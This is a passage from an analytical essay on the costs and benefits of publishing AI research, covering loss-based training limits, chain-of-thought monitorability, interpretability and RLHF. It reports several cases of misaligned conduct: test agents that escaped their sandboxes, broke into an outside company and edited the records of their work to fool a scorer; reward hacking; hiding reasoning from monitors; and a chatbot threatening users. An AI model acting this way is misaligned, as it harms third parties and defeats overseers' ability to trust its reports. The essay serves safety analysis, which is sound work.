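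The sevenfold figure is rough. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit, and the steep line rests on less than a year of releases. Progress along the earlier line was also uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within months of each other, and then hardly moved for almost three years. If the earlier line started at GPT-4, its slope would be close to zero and the ratio would be far larger than seven.

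The record also doesn't separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That chart would show whether OpenAI's recent progress came from using more computing power or from using the same power better. This would make it more useful for forecasting, but competitors could also learn much more from it about how good OpenAI's methods are.

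### Whether the curve is an artefact

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. If so, one possible cause is that OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually covers the same text with fewer tokens, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. If the new system used 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old scale. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the flat stretch after GPT-4 could hide some progress. The switch wouldn't explain the fall in 2026, however, unless OpenAI had changed its tokens again.

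Another of Ord's objections is that the test consists of code. Developers have trained recent models on more code, so the models may have improved more on the test than in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence about this from models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov measured their losses on ordinary web text, code and a mixture of other material, all of it newer than the models' training data. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main result barely depended on which set he used. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more sharply than the developers of those models did.

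OpenAI could answer most of the question by publishing the same models' losses on several kinds of text, corrected for tokens. This would reveal little more to rivals about its methods.

### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point." He proposed that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then set another limit. One example he gave of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. He expects chain-of-thought monitoring to get less reliable as models improve, and expects models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

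A common limit could solve the leader's problem. A lab that pauses loses much less ground if its rivals have to pause at the same point than if it pauses alone. Altman and Brockman also argued that shared standards would keep the more cautious companies from being put at a disadvantage. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as confidence in safety methods grew.

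But a fixed limit lets rivals catch up with the leader. Suppose the leader reaches a loss of 0.70 in March and has to wait there. Its rival reaches the same loss in May, and the limit rises in September, when researchers reach the milestone. By then the leader has lost its two-month lead on this measure. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model with public information, Δ, the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, is then zero, and the leader can't take any precautions without falling behind until the next limit. The leader also has the least reason to sign an agreement that sets such a limit.

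A limit on speed would avoid this. If every company could improve its models only by a set amount each month, the leader would keep its lead and have time for safety work. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, and Pachocki's post links to that essay. In the November sequel, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and speed limits meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

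### Scores that companies can't compare

A common limit requires a common scale, which companies don't have. On the day of Pachocki's post, Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which makes Anthropic's loss per token lower even if both companies' models predict text equally well (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

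For example, suppose two models predict a 4,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. One company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80. The other splits it into 1,250 tokens and reports 0.64. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this, because both models then score 0.20. OpenAI staff quickly replied that such an adjustment was easy and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim thought that people proposing a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain how to make it fair.

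Correcting for tokens isn't enough, because each company also tests its models on its own code. A company with repetitive code will report lower losses than one with less predictable code. The companies would need to use the same test and keep it out of everyone's training data, so in practice an outsider would have to keep it.

Companies could also cheat. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought it was surely easy to make a model's perplexity worse while barely harming the abilities that matter. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. A subtler trick would be to have the model put 10% of its probability on a meaningless token at every step, then ignore that token when the model is used. The probability of every correct token falls by a tenth, so the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with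 a true loss of 0.66 would have a reported loss of about 0.765 and appear well short of the limit, although its answers would be unchanged.

Davidmanheim replied that loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. That seems right for honest mistakes and gradual drift, but a company that intends to deceive can do so with one line of code, and only someone with access to the model would catch it. The public can't check OpenAI's existing figures either, because they come from private code.

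The companies' scores don't share a scale, so a rival that reads OpenAI's record learns how fast OpenAI is improving but not exactly how far ahead or behind the rival is. Adjusting the scores enough to set a common limit would also make it possible to rank the companies. The agreement would therefore have the drawback of showing competitors where they stand in the race, unless the companies show their scores only to an evaluator who reports whether each has reached the limit.

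### What a cap on pretraining would miss

Loss doesn't account for the later stages of training, and Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without reducing their perplexity. Anthropic's Kaplan made this a central objection on 4 December. He called OpenAI's disclosure a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind", but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

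Kaplan argued that if a rule capped only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying "that may be a more dangerous path". A limit based on loss would treat GPT-4o and the much more capable o3 the same.

The second path would be more dangerous because it relies more on reinforcement learning. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text that people mostly wrote, while reinforcement learning teaches it to do whatever earns a high score, which may include deceiving the grader or exploiting a gap in its restrictions. The agent that leaked users' images did so during a training task. More of this training on the same base model could produce a system that is nearly as capable but harder to trust.

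Ivanov's study gives an idea of how much progress a cap would leave. It covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a simple equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from the loss of its base model and its release date:

score = a + b × (loss) + d × (date)

The coefficient d, the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points, while the best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year. Progress at a fixed loss was therefore about 52% as fast as progress overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, capping loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress.

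That is an upper limit on the slowdown because Ivanov's data come from a period without a cap, when developers could divide their money between pretraining and the later stages. Kaplan warns that a cap would leave them only the later stages to spend it on, and these might then improve faster than before. Diminishing returns could slow that improvement, since the later stages may be able to add only a limited amount to a base model of fixed quality, but nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

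Half speed would still be a large slowdown, and Ivanov notes that it might even be the right amount. Stein-Perlman objected more fundamentally that a cap on finished models would create an overhang of unused methods, which a foreign government could also steal. He would rather limit the computing power companies use, or make them wait before they deploy new models. Cotra welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around in many possible schemes. The two views are compatible if loss is one of several measures, as Pachocki proposed, and the others cover reinforcement learning.

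### Whether the disclosure shortened timelines

The score of OpenAI's unreleased internal model was probably the most sensitive information in the record, because rivals had no other way to measure that model. The model was clearly better than GPT-6.2, so rivals learned that OpenAI had made more progress than its products showed. A competitor that had thought it was level with OpenAI might then cut its testing short, as the theoretical models of races predict.

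Pachocki's comments may have done more than the data to encourage a race. He linked a loss of 0.76 to breakthroughs in mathematics, expected further transformative capabilities at around 0.70, and wrote that an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He meant this as a reason for limits, but an executive at another company could read it as a description of what there is to gain and roughly how far away it is.

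It's still unlikely that the disclosure brought transformative AI forward by very much. The leading companies were already spending as fast as they could on chips, and anyone could see from OpenAI's products in 2026 that its models had improved quickly. Suppose the cost was three days. Suppose also that an agreed limit would halve the pace of progress for one year, which would delay transformative AI by about six months. The disclosure then breaks even if it made such an agreement about 1.6 percentage points more likely:

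3 days / 183 days ≈ 0.016

If companies used stored progress to win back half the delay after the limit ended, the figure would be 3.3 points. If the disclosure had shortened timelines by three weeks instead of three days, and companies won back none of the delay, it would be over 11 points. The calculation counts only time, so it leaves out any precautions that rivals dropped because they felt behind, and anything researchers and governments learned from the record, whether or not it led to a limit.

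The best evidence that the disclosure helped is Anthropic's response. On 30 November, thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's and offered to work on shared measures. In the models of races, teams receive information and then each acts in its own interest. Here, one company's disclosure led another to disclose, and Kaplan also brought up outside evaluators, which OpenAI's posts had left out.

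It's less clear how much of this would have happened anyway. Amodei had asked for a slower pace two months before OpenAI published anything, and Anthropic had already committed to giving evaluators the same access as an employee. METR had been inside the company for weeks, and Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, suspects that METR's unredacted report already contained Anthropic's loss figures. If so, the main decision left to Anthropic was whether to publish them.

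Better evidence would be a test that several companies take under the same evaluator, followed by a written limit that specifies a number and a milestone, both of which Pachocki's proposal leaves open. The strongest evidence would come if the first company to reach the limit waited, even with its rivals close behind and the milestone still some way off. Evidence of harm would be companies moving money into pretraining and citing OpenAI's curve as the reason, or hurrying to finish their largest training runs before any limit took effect.

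## Results that change which kind of AI gets built

Some publications give developers a different kind of AI to build, unlike OpenAI's loss record, which showed rivals how fast the company was improving its models. If there are several routes to transformative AI, a result that draws developers onto a safer one may be worth publishing even if it also gets them there sooner. Christiano made this argument about language model agents in 2023, and similar arguments support publishing interpretability research and methods for training on human feedback.

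### The condition a safer design has to meet

A safer design reduces risk only if developers build it instead of a more dangerous one. If they combine the two, publishing it may only make the dangerous design more capable. The safer design also has to stay safe as companies keep changing it to improve its performance.

Let R_D be the chance of catastrophe if transformative AI has the dangerous design, and R_S the chance if it has the safer design as first published. Let Δq be the increase in the probability that developers build the safer design instead, and s the share of its safety advantage that survives further optimisation. The benefit of steering is then

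B = Δq × s × (R_D − R_S)

and publishing helps if B is greater than the acceleration cost, m × h.

Suppose R_D is 20%, R_S is 10%, and a paper makes developers two percentage points more likely to choose the safer design. If the whole advantage survives, the paper lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. If each lost month does 0.1 points of harm, as in the earlier example, the paper could shorten timelines by up to two months and still do good. If only a quarter of the advantage survives, the limit is half a month. If developers would have chosen the safer design anyway, Δq is zero and the paper has no steering benefit.

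One reader who replied to Christiano saw that last point as the crux for sharing research on agents. If agents were clearly the easiest route to powerful AI, companies would take it without encouragement. Publishing would matter more if a less safe route looked about as easy, but the reader didn't know of one.

### Why language model agents looked safe

In 2023 a language model agent was usually an ordinary language model prompted repeatedly by a program called a scaffold. AutoGPT, a popular example, had the model split a goal into steps, attempt each step and look at the result before choosing the next.

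Christiano thought such agents were unusually safe partly because each part did a task that a person could understand and passed on its result in readable form. An overseer could therefore see what the system was doing and why, and could step in at many points.

Agents could also use weaker models. If a good scaffold lets a modest model do the work of a larger one, developers can reach the same capability while relying less on training a large, opaque system as a single unit, which was Christiano's greatest worry. He thought the danger of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training while pursuing other goals, was directly tied to the complexity of the unit being trained.

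Christiano also expected less reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want. An agent like AutoGPT chose steps that a person would approve of, given the goal, so nobody had to turn the goal into a number that the agent could exploit. He thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared.

He held capability fixed in his comparison and thought the world would be safer with slightly better agents and slightly smaller models. That meets the first half of the condition by definition, but better agents running on equally large models don't meet it.

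In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini went further. They argued that the rise of these agents should cut estimates of the risk from misaligned AI by about a factor of ten, and that research on them deserves priority. If the dangerous design carried a 20% risk, the safer one would carry 2%. Each percentage point of Δq would then reduce risk by 0.18 points, enough to offset nearly two months of acceleration, as long as the safer design stayed safe.

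### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, didn't expect AI systems to keep splitting their work into steps that people understand. He thought the fastest way to build a capable agent was end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers give a model long, complicated tasks and reward it for the final result. This training doesn't require the model to work in such steps. Habryka considered it one of the worst ways for AI to develop, because the resulting systems would be hard to audit or align.

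He also doubted that the readable design worked. AutoGPT mostly failed at its tasks, and he knew of hardly any task where splitting the work among several model calls did better than one well-written prompt. He predicted that as models improved, their written reasoning would less accurately reflect how they reached their answers, and that more of the reasoning would happen inside the model.

Christiano replied that language models got their results by imitating the steps people take when they think. He offered to bet that the gaps would widen between a model's performance with snap judgements, with written reasoning, and with tools. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference.

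Christiano knew that plain imitation might not be competitive. He suggested training models with rewards based on an overseer's judgement of each step, made before anyone saw its consequences. He thought this would be about as safe as imitation and more likely to keep up with rival methods, but that there was a good chance it would still fall short. Another participant expected a commercially successful agent to create huge pressure for improvement, and thought developers would respond by adding optimisation that removed the safety benefits.

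Neither side of this debate about how to steer the field knew that OpenAI already had evidence of which way the field would go. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that in mid-2023 an internal project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. The public did not learn what such models could do until more than a year later.

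### How the predictions turned out

Habryka was right about the training method, since reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning and the gains were large, as o3's lead over GPT-4o showed. But reinforcement learning mainly taught these models to reason at length in text before answering, so Christiano was right that written reasoning would matter more and more.

| Prediction from 2023 | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
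|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and tools will add more and more to what models can do | Christiano | Right |
| End-to-end training will make at most a marginal difference | Christiano | Wrong |
| Agents may become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appears | Christiano | Probably wrong |
| Companies will train agents end to end, with large gains | Habryka | Right |
| Written reasoning will become less faithful, and hidden reasoning will replace it | Habryka | Partly right, and becoming more so |

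*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident that is relevant to the third row. Agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their work because they believed a scorer would read them. They had altered roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated, all in small ways.

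The same incident is good evidence that written reasoning is still useful. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research had to reconstruct what happened mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. OpenAI concluded that its usual monitoring of that reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitoring wasn't running.

### Whether the reasoning will stay readable

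How well such monitoring works depends on a model's monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Written reasoning helps because a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A model with 100 layers can do at most about 100 steps of computation in sequence before it has to write something down. If a problem needs thousands of steps, the model has to put intermediate results into text and read them back. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Tomek Korbak argued that transformers have to use readable reasoning as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks. He thought critics exaggerated how unfaithful this reasoning was by testing models on problems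 they could solve without it.

Habryka agreed that models need visible reasoning for the hardest problems, but thought they could easily do the rest internally. The two views are compatible, but which problems count as the hardest changes as models improve. If planning a data theft takes 300 sequential steps, the 100-layer model has to write down part of the plan. A later model that could do 300 steps internally wouldn't have to, although the theft would be just as harmful.

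The findings from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, concluded that written reasoning can mislead and isn't enough for trustworthy interpretability. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) was more encouraging, finding that larger models follow their written steps more. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were bad at deliberately changing how their reasoning looked, which makes it hard for them to hide a plan from a monitor.

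By the end of 2026 the outlook was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Lower perplexity in the base model and some architecture changes increased how much models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase their control over what they write. These measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of models.

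Architecture could matter most, because it can remove a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a technique called recurrent depth, which runs information through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Eight passes through 100 layers would allow about 800 sequential steps instead of 100, none of which people could read.

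The safety of readable agents held up better than Habryka expected through the first three years of heavy optimisation, and it is now weakening for roughly the reasons he gave. In the formula, s was well above zero in 2026, but anyone estimating it for a publication today should expect it to fall.

### Using publications to keep reasoning readable

Christiano's argument was about publishing results on agents. Publishing the reasons for keeping a design safe is a more direct way to influence which kind of AI gets built. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described the ability to monitor models' reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for safety, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The paper offered no better way to train a model, so it probably sped up AI development very little, if at all.

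Companies did respond to the paper, but a published argument can apparently persuade a company to measure a problem more easily than to give up performance. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommended that developers create and publish standard tests of monitorability. OpenAI has since published detailed research on what damages it. But if the reports about Astra are accurate, the paper didn't stop OpenAI from adopting an architecture that does more of its reasoning out of sight. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) cited the paper when warning that the new technique might make monitoring difficult or impossible.

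A publication that made readable reasoning cheaper to keep might have a better chance. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure they use is mutual information,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where C is the written reasoning, Y is the output and H is uncertainty. It is high when reading the reasoning removes most of the uncertainty about what the model will do. They tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because its training had penalised it for getting caught by a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. This doesn't require developers to abandon reinforcement learning, so it asks much less of them than a return to the agents of 2023 would.

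Publishing measurements could steer developers toward or away from models whose reasoning can be monitored. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every leading lab to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of task its models can do without written reasoning. Regulators could use that to see when monitoring will stop working. A competitor could use the same figures to learn which architectures are best at hidden reasoning, which also makes models faster and cheaper to run. Publishing the trend without the architectural details would still give regulators most of the warning and would help competitors less.

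Readable reasoning also protects outsiders less than the term suggests, because companies can hide it. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Google stopped showing users the raw reasoning of its Gemini models. A company's own staff and selected evaluators can still check hidden reasoning, but most other people can't.

### Interpretability and its side effects

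If models stop writing down the important parts of their reasoning, overseers will need to examine what happens inside them. Interpretability research aims to make this possible, and a better understanding of neural networks may also help people build better ones.

In 2023, safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether the field should publish its findings. They started from strong reasons to do so. Making AI safe probably requires many people to build on one another's work, newcomers need publications to get hired, and researchers check their results more carefully when they know others will read them. Against this they set three routes by which interpretability could make AI more capable:

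- It could directly produce a better design. They knew of no case where making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable or efficient.
- It could give other researchers an idea. They knew of two capability papers whose authors confirmed that work on "induction heads" had been a core motivation.
- It could speed up trial and error. A developer who could see whether a model had learned a concept would need fewer training runs to teach it.

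They didn't find the short list of past gains very reassuring. The better a tool reveals how a model works, the more it probably helps people make the model both safer and stronger. Interpretability might have contributed little to capability only because it wasn't yet good enough to contribute much to anything. Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher they consulted, thought that reliably detecting deception might require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. People who understood models that well could probably also make them far more capable.

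Hobbhahn and Chan also considered a result that could change which kind of AI gets built. Suppose researchers worked out how a transformer packs many concepts into the same neurons, and used this to build one that was cheaper to run and easier to interpret. This kind of progress might be better than progress through scale and trial and error. But they expected other developers to modify the new design by trial and error until it was hard to interpret again, so it would not meet the second half of the condition. They therefore recommended showing the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first.

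### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

An induction head is a small mechanism inside a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If the text has already contained "Mrs Dalloway" and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the mechanism finds the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely. Anthropic's researchers described it in 2022 while trying to explain how models learn from the text in their input.

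"Hungry Hungry Hippos" (H3), a December 2022 paper from a group working on faster language models, used the finding. The group wanted to replace most of a transformer's attention, the part that compares each token with all the earlier ones. Attention takes much more computation on long texts because the number of comparisons grows with n², where n is the number of tokens. State space models carry forward a compressed summary of the text, and their computation grows only with n log n. Leaving aside constant factors, that is about 100 times less for 1,000 tokens and about 6,000 times less for 100,000.

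State space models had been worse than transformers at language, and research on induction heads suggested this was because they were bad at recalling an earlier token and comparing it with the current one. The H3 team tested for this weakness and designed a new layer to fix it. Hyena later built on H3 and also cited the work on induction heads.

People in AI safety disagreed about how much this mattered. For some it was the first real example of a danger that had been theoretical. One critic judged the whole field harmful on balance because capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and more people work on them, so any new insight will mostly benefit capabilities. Another participant pointed out that this doesn't follow, since developers who already have many ways to improve their models may gain little from one more, while a single workable method could matter a great deal to safety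 researchers who have none.

Chan thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much. As far as he knew, none of the capability papers that credited interpretability had contributed to the best models, and few clever changes to neural networks still help once the networks get much larger. But he added that when so few ideas last, a short record of failures is weak evidence about the next idea, and one success could have a very large effect.

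H3 has since had more influence than Chan suggested. Mamba, a later and more successful state space model, uses a simplified version of H3's design, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) combines Mamba with a transformer. But interpretability contributed little to this work. Research on state space models began before anyone had described induction heads, and the H3 team might have found the weakness through ordinary testing.

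### Whether to close the research when it succeeds

Nate Soares, who had doubted the value of published capability tests, also wanted limits on publishing interpretability research. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supported the research and thought secrecy would hold back a young field that needed to grow. But he expected that if it ever became good enough to help substantially with safety, it would produce serious capability gains before it had solved the safety problem. He wanted researchers to go private before then and share their findings freely within a network of people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepted that publishing could in principle shorten timelines and still improve humanity's chances, but suspected that in practice it didn't.

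Two of the people Hobbhahn and Chan consulted disagreed. Richard Ngo thought publishing almost all of this research was straightforwardly good and that its dangers were a low priority. He suspected that objectors were following a moral rule against contributing to capabilities more than weighing the effects. Neel Nanda wanted a large, thriving field and thought a standard of "do no harm" would paralyse it. He thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing whether to publish, since work too dangerous to publish is usually not worth doing. But he did think researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve capabilities without teaching them anything about interpretability.

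A simple model shows where Soares and Nanda part ways. Let u be how powerful interpretability has become, a the safety benefit of publishing per unit of u, and b the harm from acceleration per unit. Let F be the benefit of openness for attracting and training researchers. Then

net effect = F + (a − b) × u

Soares thinks b is larger than a, so openness is good while the field is weak and becomes harmful once u exceeds F / (b − a). Nanda thinks a is larger than b, so the case for openness gets stronger as the field improves. Progress so far can't show who is right because u has been small.

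One of Soares's readers objected that he was treating interpretability as a search for one big insight. If it is closer to engineering, it will improve as thousands of people use the same tools, report bugs and fix them, and secrecy prevents that. The reader would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models. If each month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, the trade is worthwhile only if the tools lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 points. That is plausible if people use the tools to catch dangerous models, but much less so if they mainly use them to improve performance.

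Christopher Potts of Stanford University gives a fuller list of the benefits to capability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). It includes H3 and a later model called BASED, better methods for steering language models, and a fix for image models that came from studying how they store information. Potts also counts the general study of attention, which led to many improvements, but he couldn't name a success for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards users in 2025, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions.

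Mechanistic interpretability also aims to improve AI directly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, lists faster and better-trained models among the field's goals. For example, developers might skip computations that don't affect the answer, or choose training data by studying how a model uses particular examples.

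Interpretability's contribution to safety was still hard to find in 2026. Henry searched METR's 91-page report on the July break-in and OpenAI's 51-page report for words such as "interpretability" and "activation", and found none. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had acknowledged in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with long tasks by large models, like those in the incident.

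Interpretability has therefore had only minor side effects, and most of the rapid progress since 2023 came from larger scale and reinforcement learning. The safety benefits have been modest too. This supports Ngo and Nanda's view on ordinary findings, since publishing them speeds up AI only slightly and the field still has a lot to learn. It doesn't rebut Soares's argument, which was about a success that hasn't happened yet.

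### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clear case of a safety method becoming part of commercial AI. In early 2023 Christiano defended his work on it from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers had to solve the simple version of the problem before they could study the harder ones, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same technical parts. He also argued that working systems would show which predicted failures actually happened.

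He thought the harm from acceleration was small, because training on good examples worked nearly as well as human feedback, and companies would have adopted human feedback once they needed it. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

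Habryka thought human feedback had shortened timelines far more. He saw it as nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it. He was the critic who estimated that ChatGPT had shortened timelines by eight to sixteen weeks, which would put human feedback's share at four to eight weeks at least, roughly ten times Christiano's figure or more. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built on a much better model than GPT-3, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

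In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened and insulted users. It had apparently learned from example conversations without human feedback, and Habryka took its behavior as evidence that the alternatives to human feedback weren't good enough for a commercial product. Others blamed poor training data and Sydney's web search, which users exploited to provoke it. The case is only a rough test because we can't separate these causes.

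Critics also questioned how safe the method was. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* warns that reinforcement learning makes a model more goal-directed. It retells Christiano's story of a model that learned to turn every passage into a description of a wedding party after OpenAI rewarded it for positive text. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* finds that the method brings new capabilities but faces many old problems, and calls on companies to disclose more about how they use it. Christiano agreed that progress on human feedback was not automatically progress on safety.

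Later events complicate Christiano's defence. Developers of reasoning models used many of the same reinforcement learning methods, but replaced people's judgements with automatic checks of the answer. That gave the models the kind of measurable goal he had hoped agents could do without. Companies would probably have developed this training anyway, so only part of the acceleration counts against the original research. But the original method, which safety researchers published to help AI learn what people want, also gave companies practice at training language models to pursue a score.

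## Independent discovery, irreversibility and who decides

The original research into human feedback deserves less blame for acceleration if companies would soon have developed the method without it. Any publication's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If another lab would publish the same result three weeks later, publishing now mostly brings the result's effects, good and bad, forward by three weeks.

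### When both sides of the sum shrink

In the earlier worked example, publishing had a benefit of 0.10 percentage points and an acceleration cost of 0.05. Those figures count in full only if nobody else would ever find the result. Now let other people find it too. Write k_B for the share of the benefit that would not have come anyway, and k_A for the same share of the acceleration. Then

net effect = k_B × B − k_A × m × h

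| Who would soon learn the result anyway | k_B | k_A | Net effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Everybody | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.005 |
| Rival labs, but not the public | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.075 |
| The public, but not rival labs | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.03 |

When both shares shrink equally, the stakes fall but the answer stays the same, so the fact that others would publish the result anyway can't make a harmful publication good. The answer changes only when the shares differ. Christiano's picture of test results resembles the third row, since people who build language models already know roughly what the models can do. The last row fits a company that publishes its training method after releasing a product, when everyone can already see what the product does.

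*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) makes a similar point about releasing model weights. Withholding them delays only those who have no other route to the same capability. If a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, release adds a share e^(−λt) of the capability to what that group could otherwise expect to have after t years. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year release adds 39% of the capability for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. This doesn't settle whether to release, because opportunistic criminals have almost no substitutes and gain nearly the full capability. When research methods are published, small developers gain the most for the same reason, but they also do the least to advance the most capable models.

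Some results can come from only one lab. For example, only OpenAI could publish the pretraining loss of its unreleased model, so neither the benefits nor the harms of that disclosure should be discounted for the chance that someone else would have published it.

### How quickly others reproduce unpublished work

Christiano doubted that simple ideas depend much on any one publication. He noted that chain-of-thought prompting appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that people inside OpenAI had discussed it before the company trained GPT-3. Programs such as AutoGPT also had several independent inventors.

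But people can discover an idea without it spreading. Google's paper on the method came out about a year and a half after GPT-3. Christiano thought the idea hadn't spread earlier because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick didn't yet work very well. The paper probably had little effect on whether the idea existed and a larger effect on how many people took it seriously.

Reasoning models are a better test, because training them is much harder than writing a prompt. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. *OpenAI o1* describes how the company withheld the training recipe but showed that reinforcement learning and more computation when answering both improved results. About ten weeks after the release, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a preview model that matched o1-preview on some mathematics and coding tests. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable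 weights. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap between o1-preview and R1 at 4.3 months, at one level of capability. Matching GPT-4 with an open model had taken more than a year, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

However, the four months may not measure independent discovery. In January 2025 David Sacks, the US president's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained its model on OpenAI's model outputs, but Fortune (2025) reported that he gave no details. DeepSeek's researchers denied to the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though they accepted that its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web. One referee, Lewis Tunstall, couldn't be completely sure that R1 hadn't copied them, but he told Scientific American for *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed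 in Landmark Paper* that other labs' attempts to replicate the recipe suggested it worked well enough without copying.

OpenAI's announcement itself gave rivals a large hint. The approach had stayed out of public view for over a year after the company's first encouraging results, but rivals caught up within months of learning that it worked. Better base models and more computing power probably explain part of that difference. Even so, a lab that announces a result but hides the method should expect to keep it secret for much less time than a lab that announces nothing.

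DeepSeek's publication also mattered, even though OpenAI had released a reasoning model first. The computer scientist Huan Sun told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. DeepSeek had spent the equivalent of only $294,000 to turn its base model into R1, so many groups could afford to try the recipe. If OpenAI had published its recipe in September 2024, those groups could have started about four months earlier.

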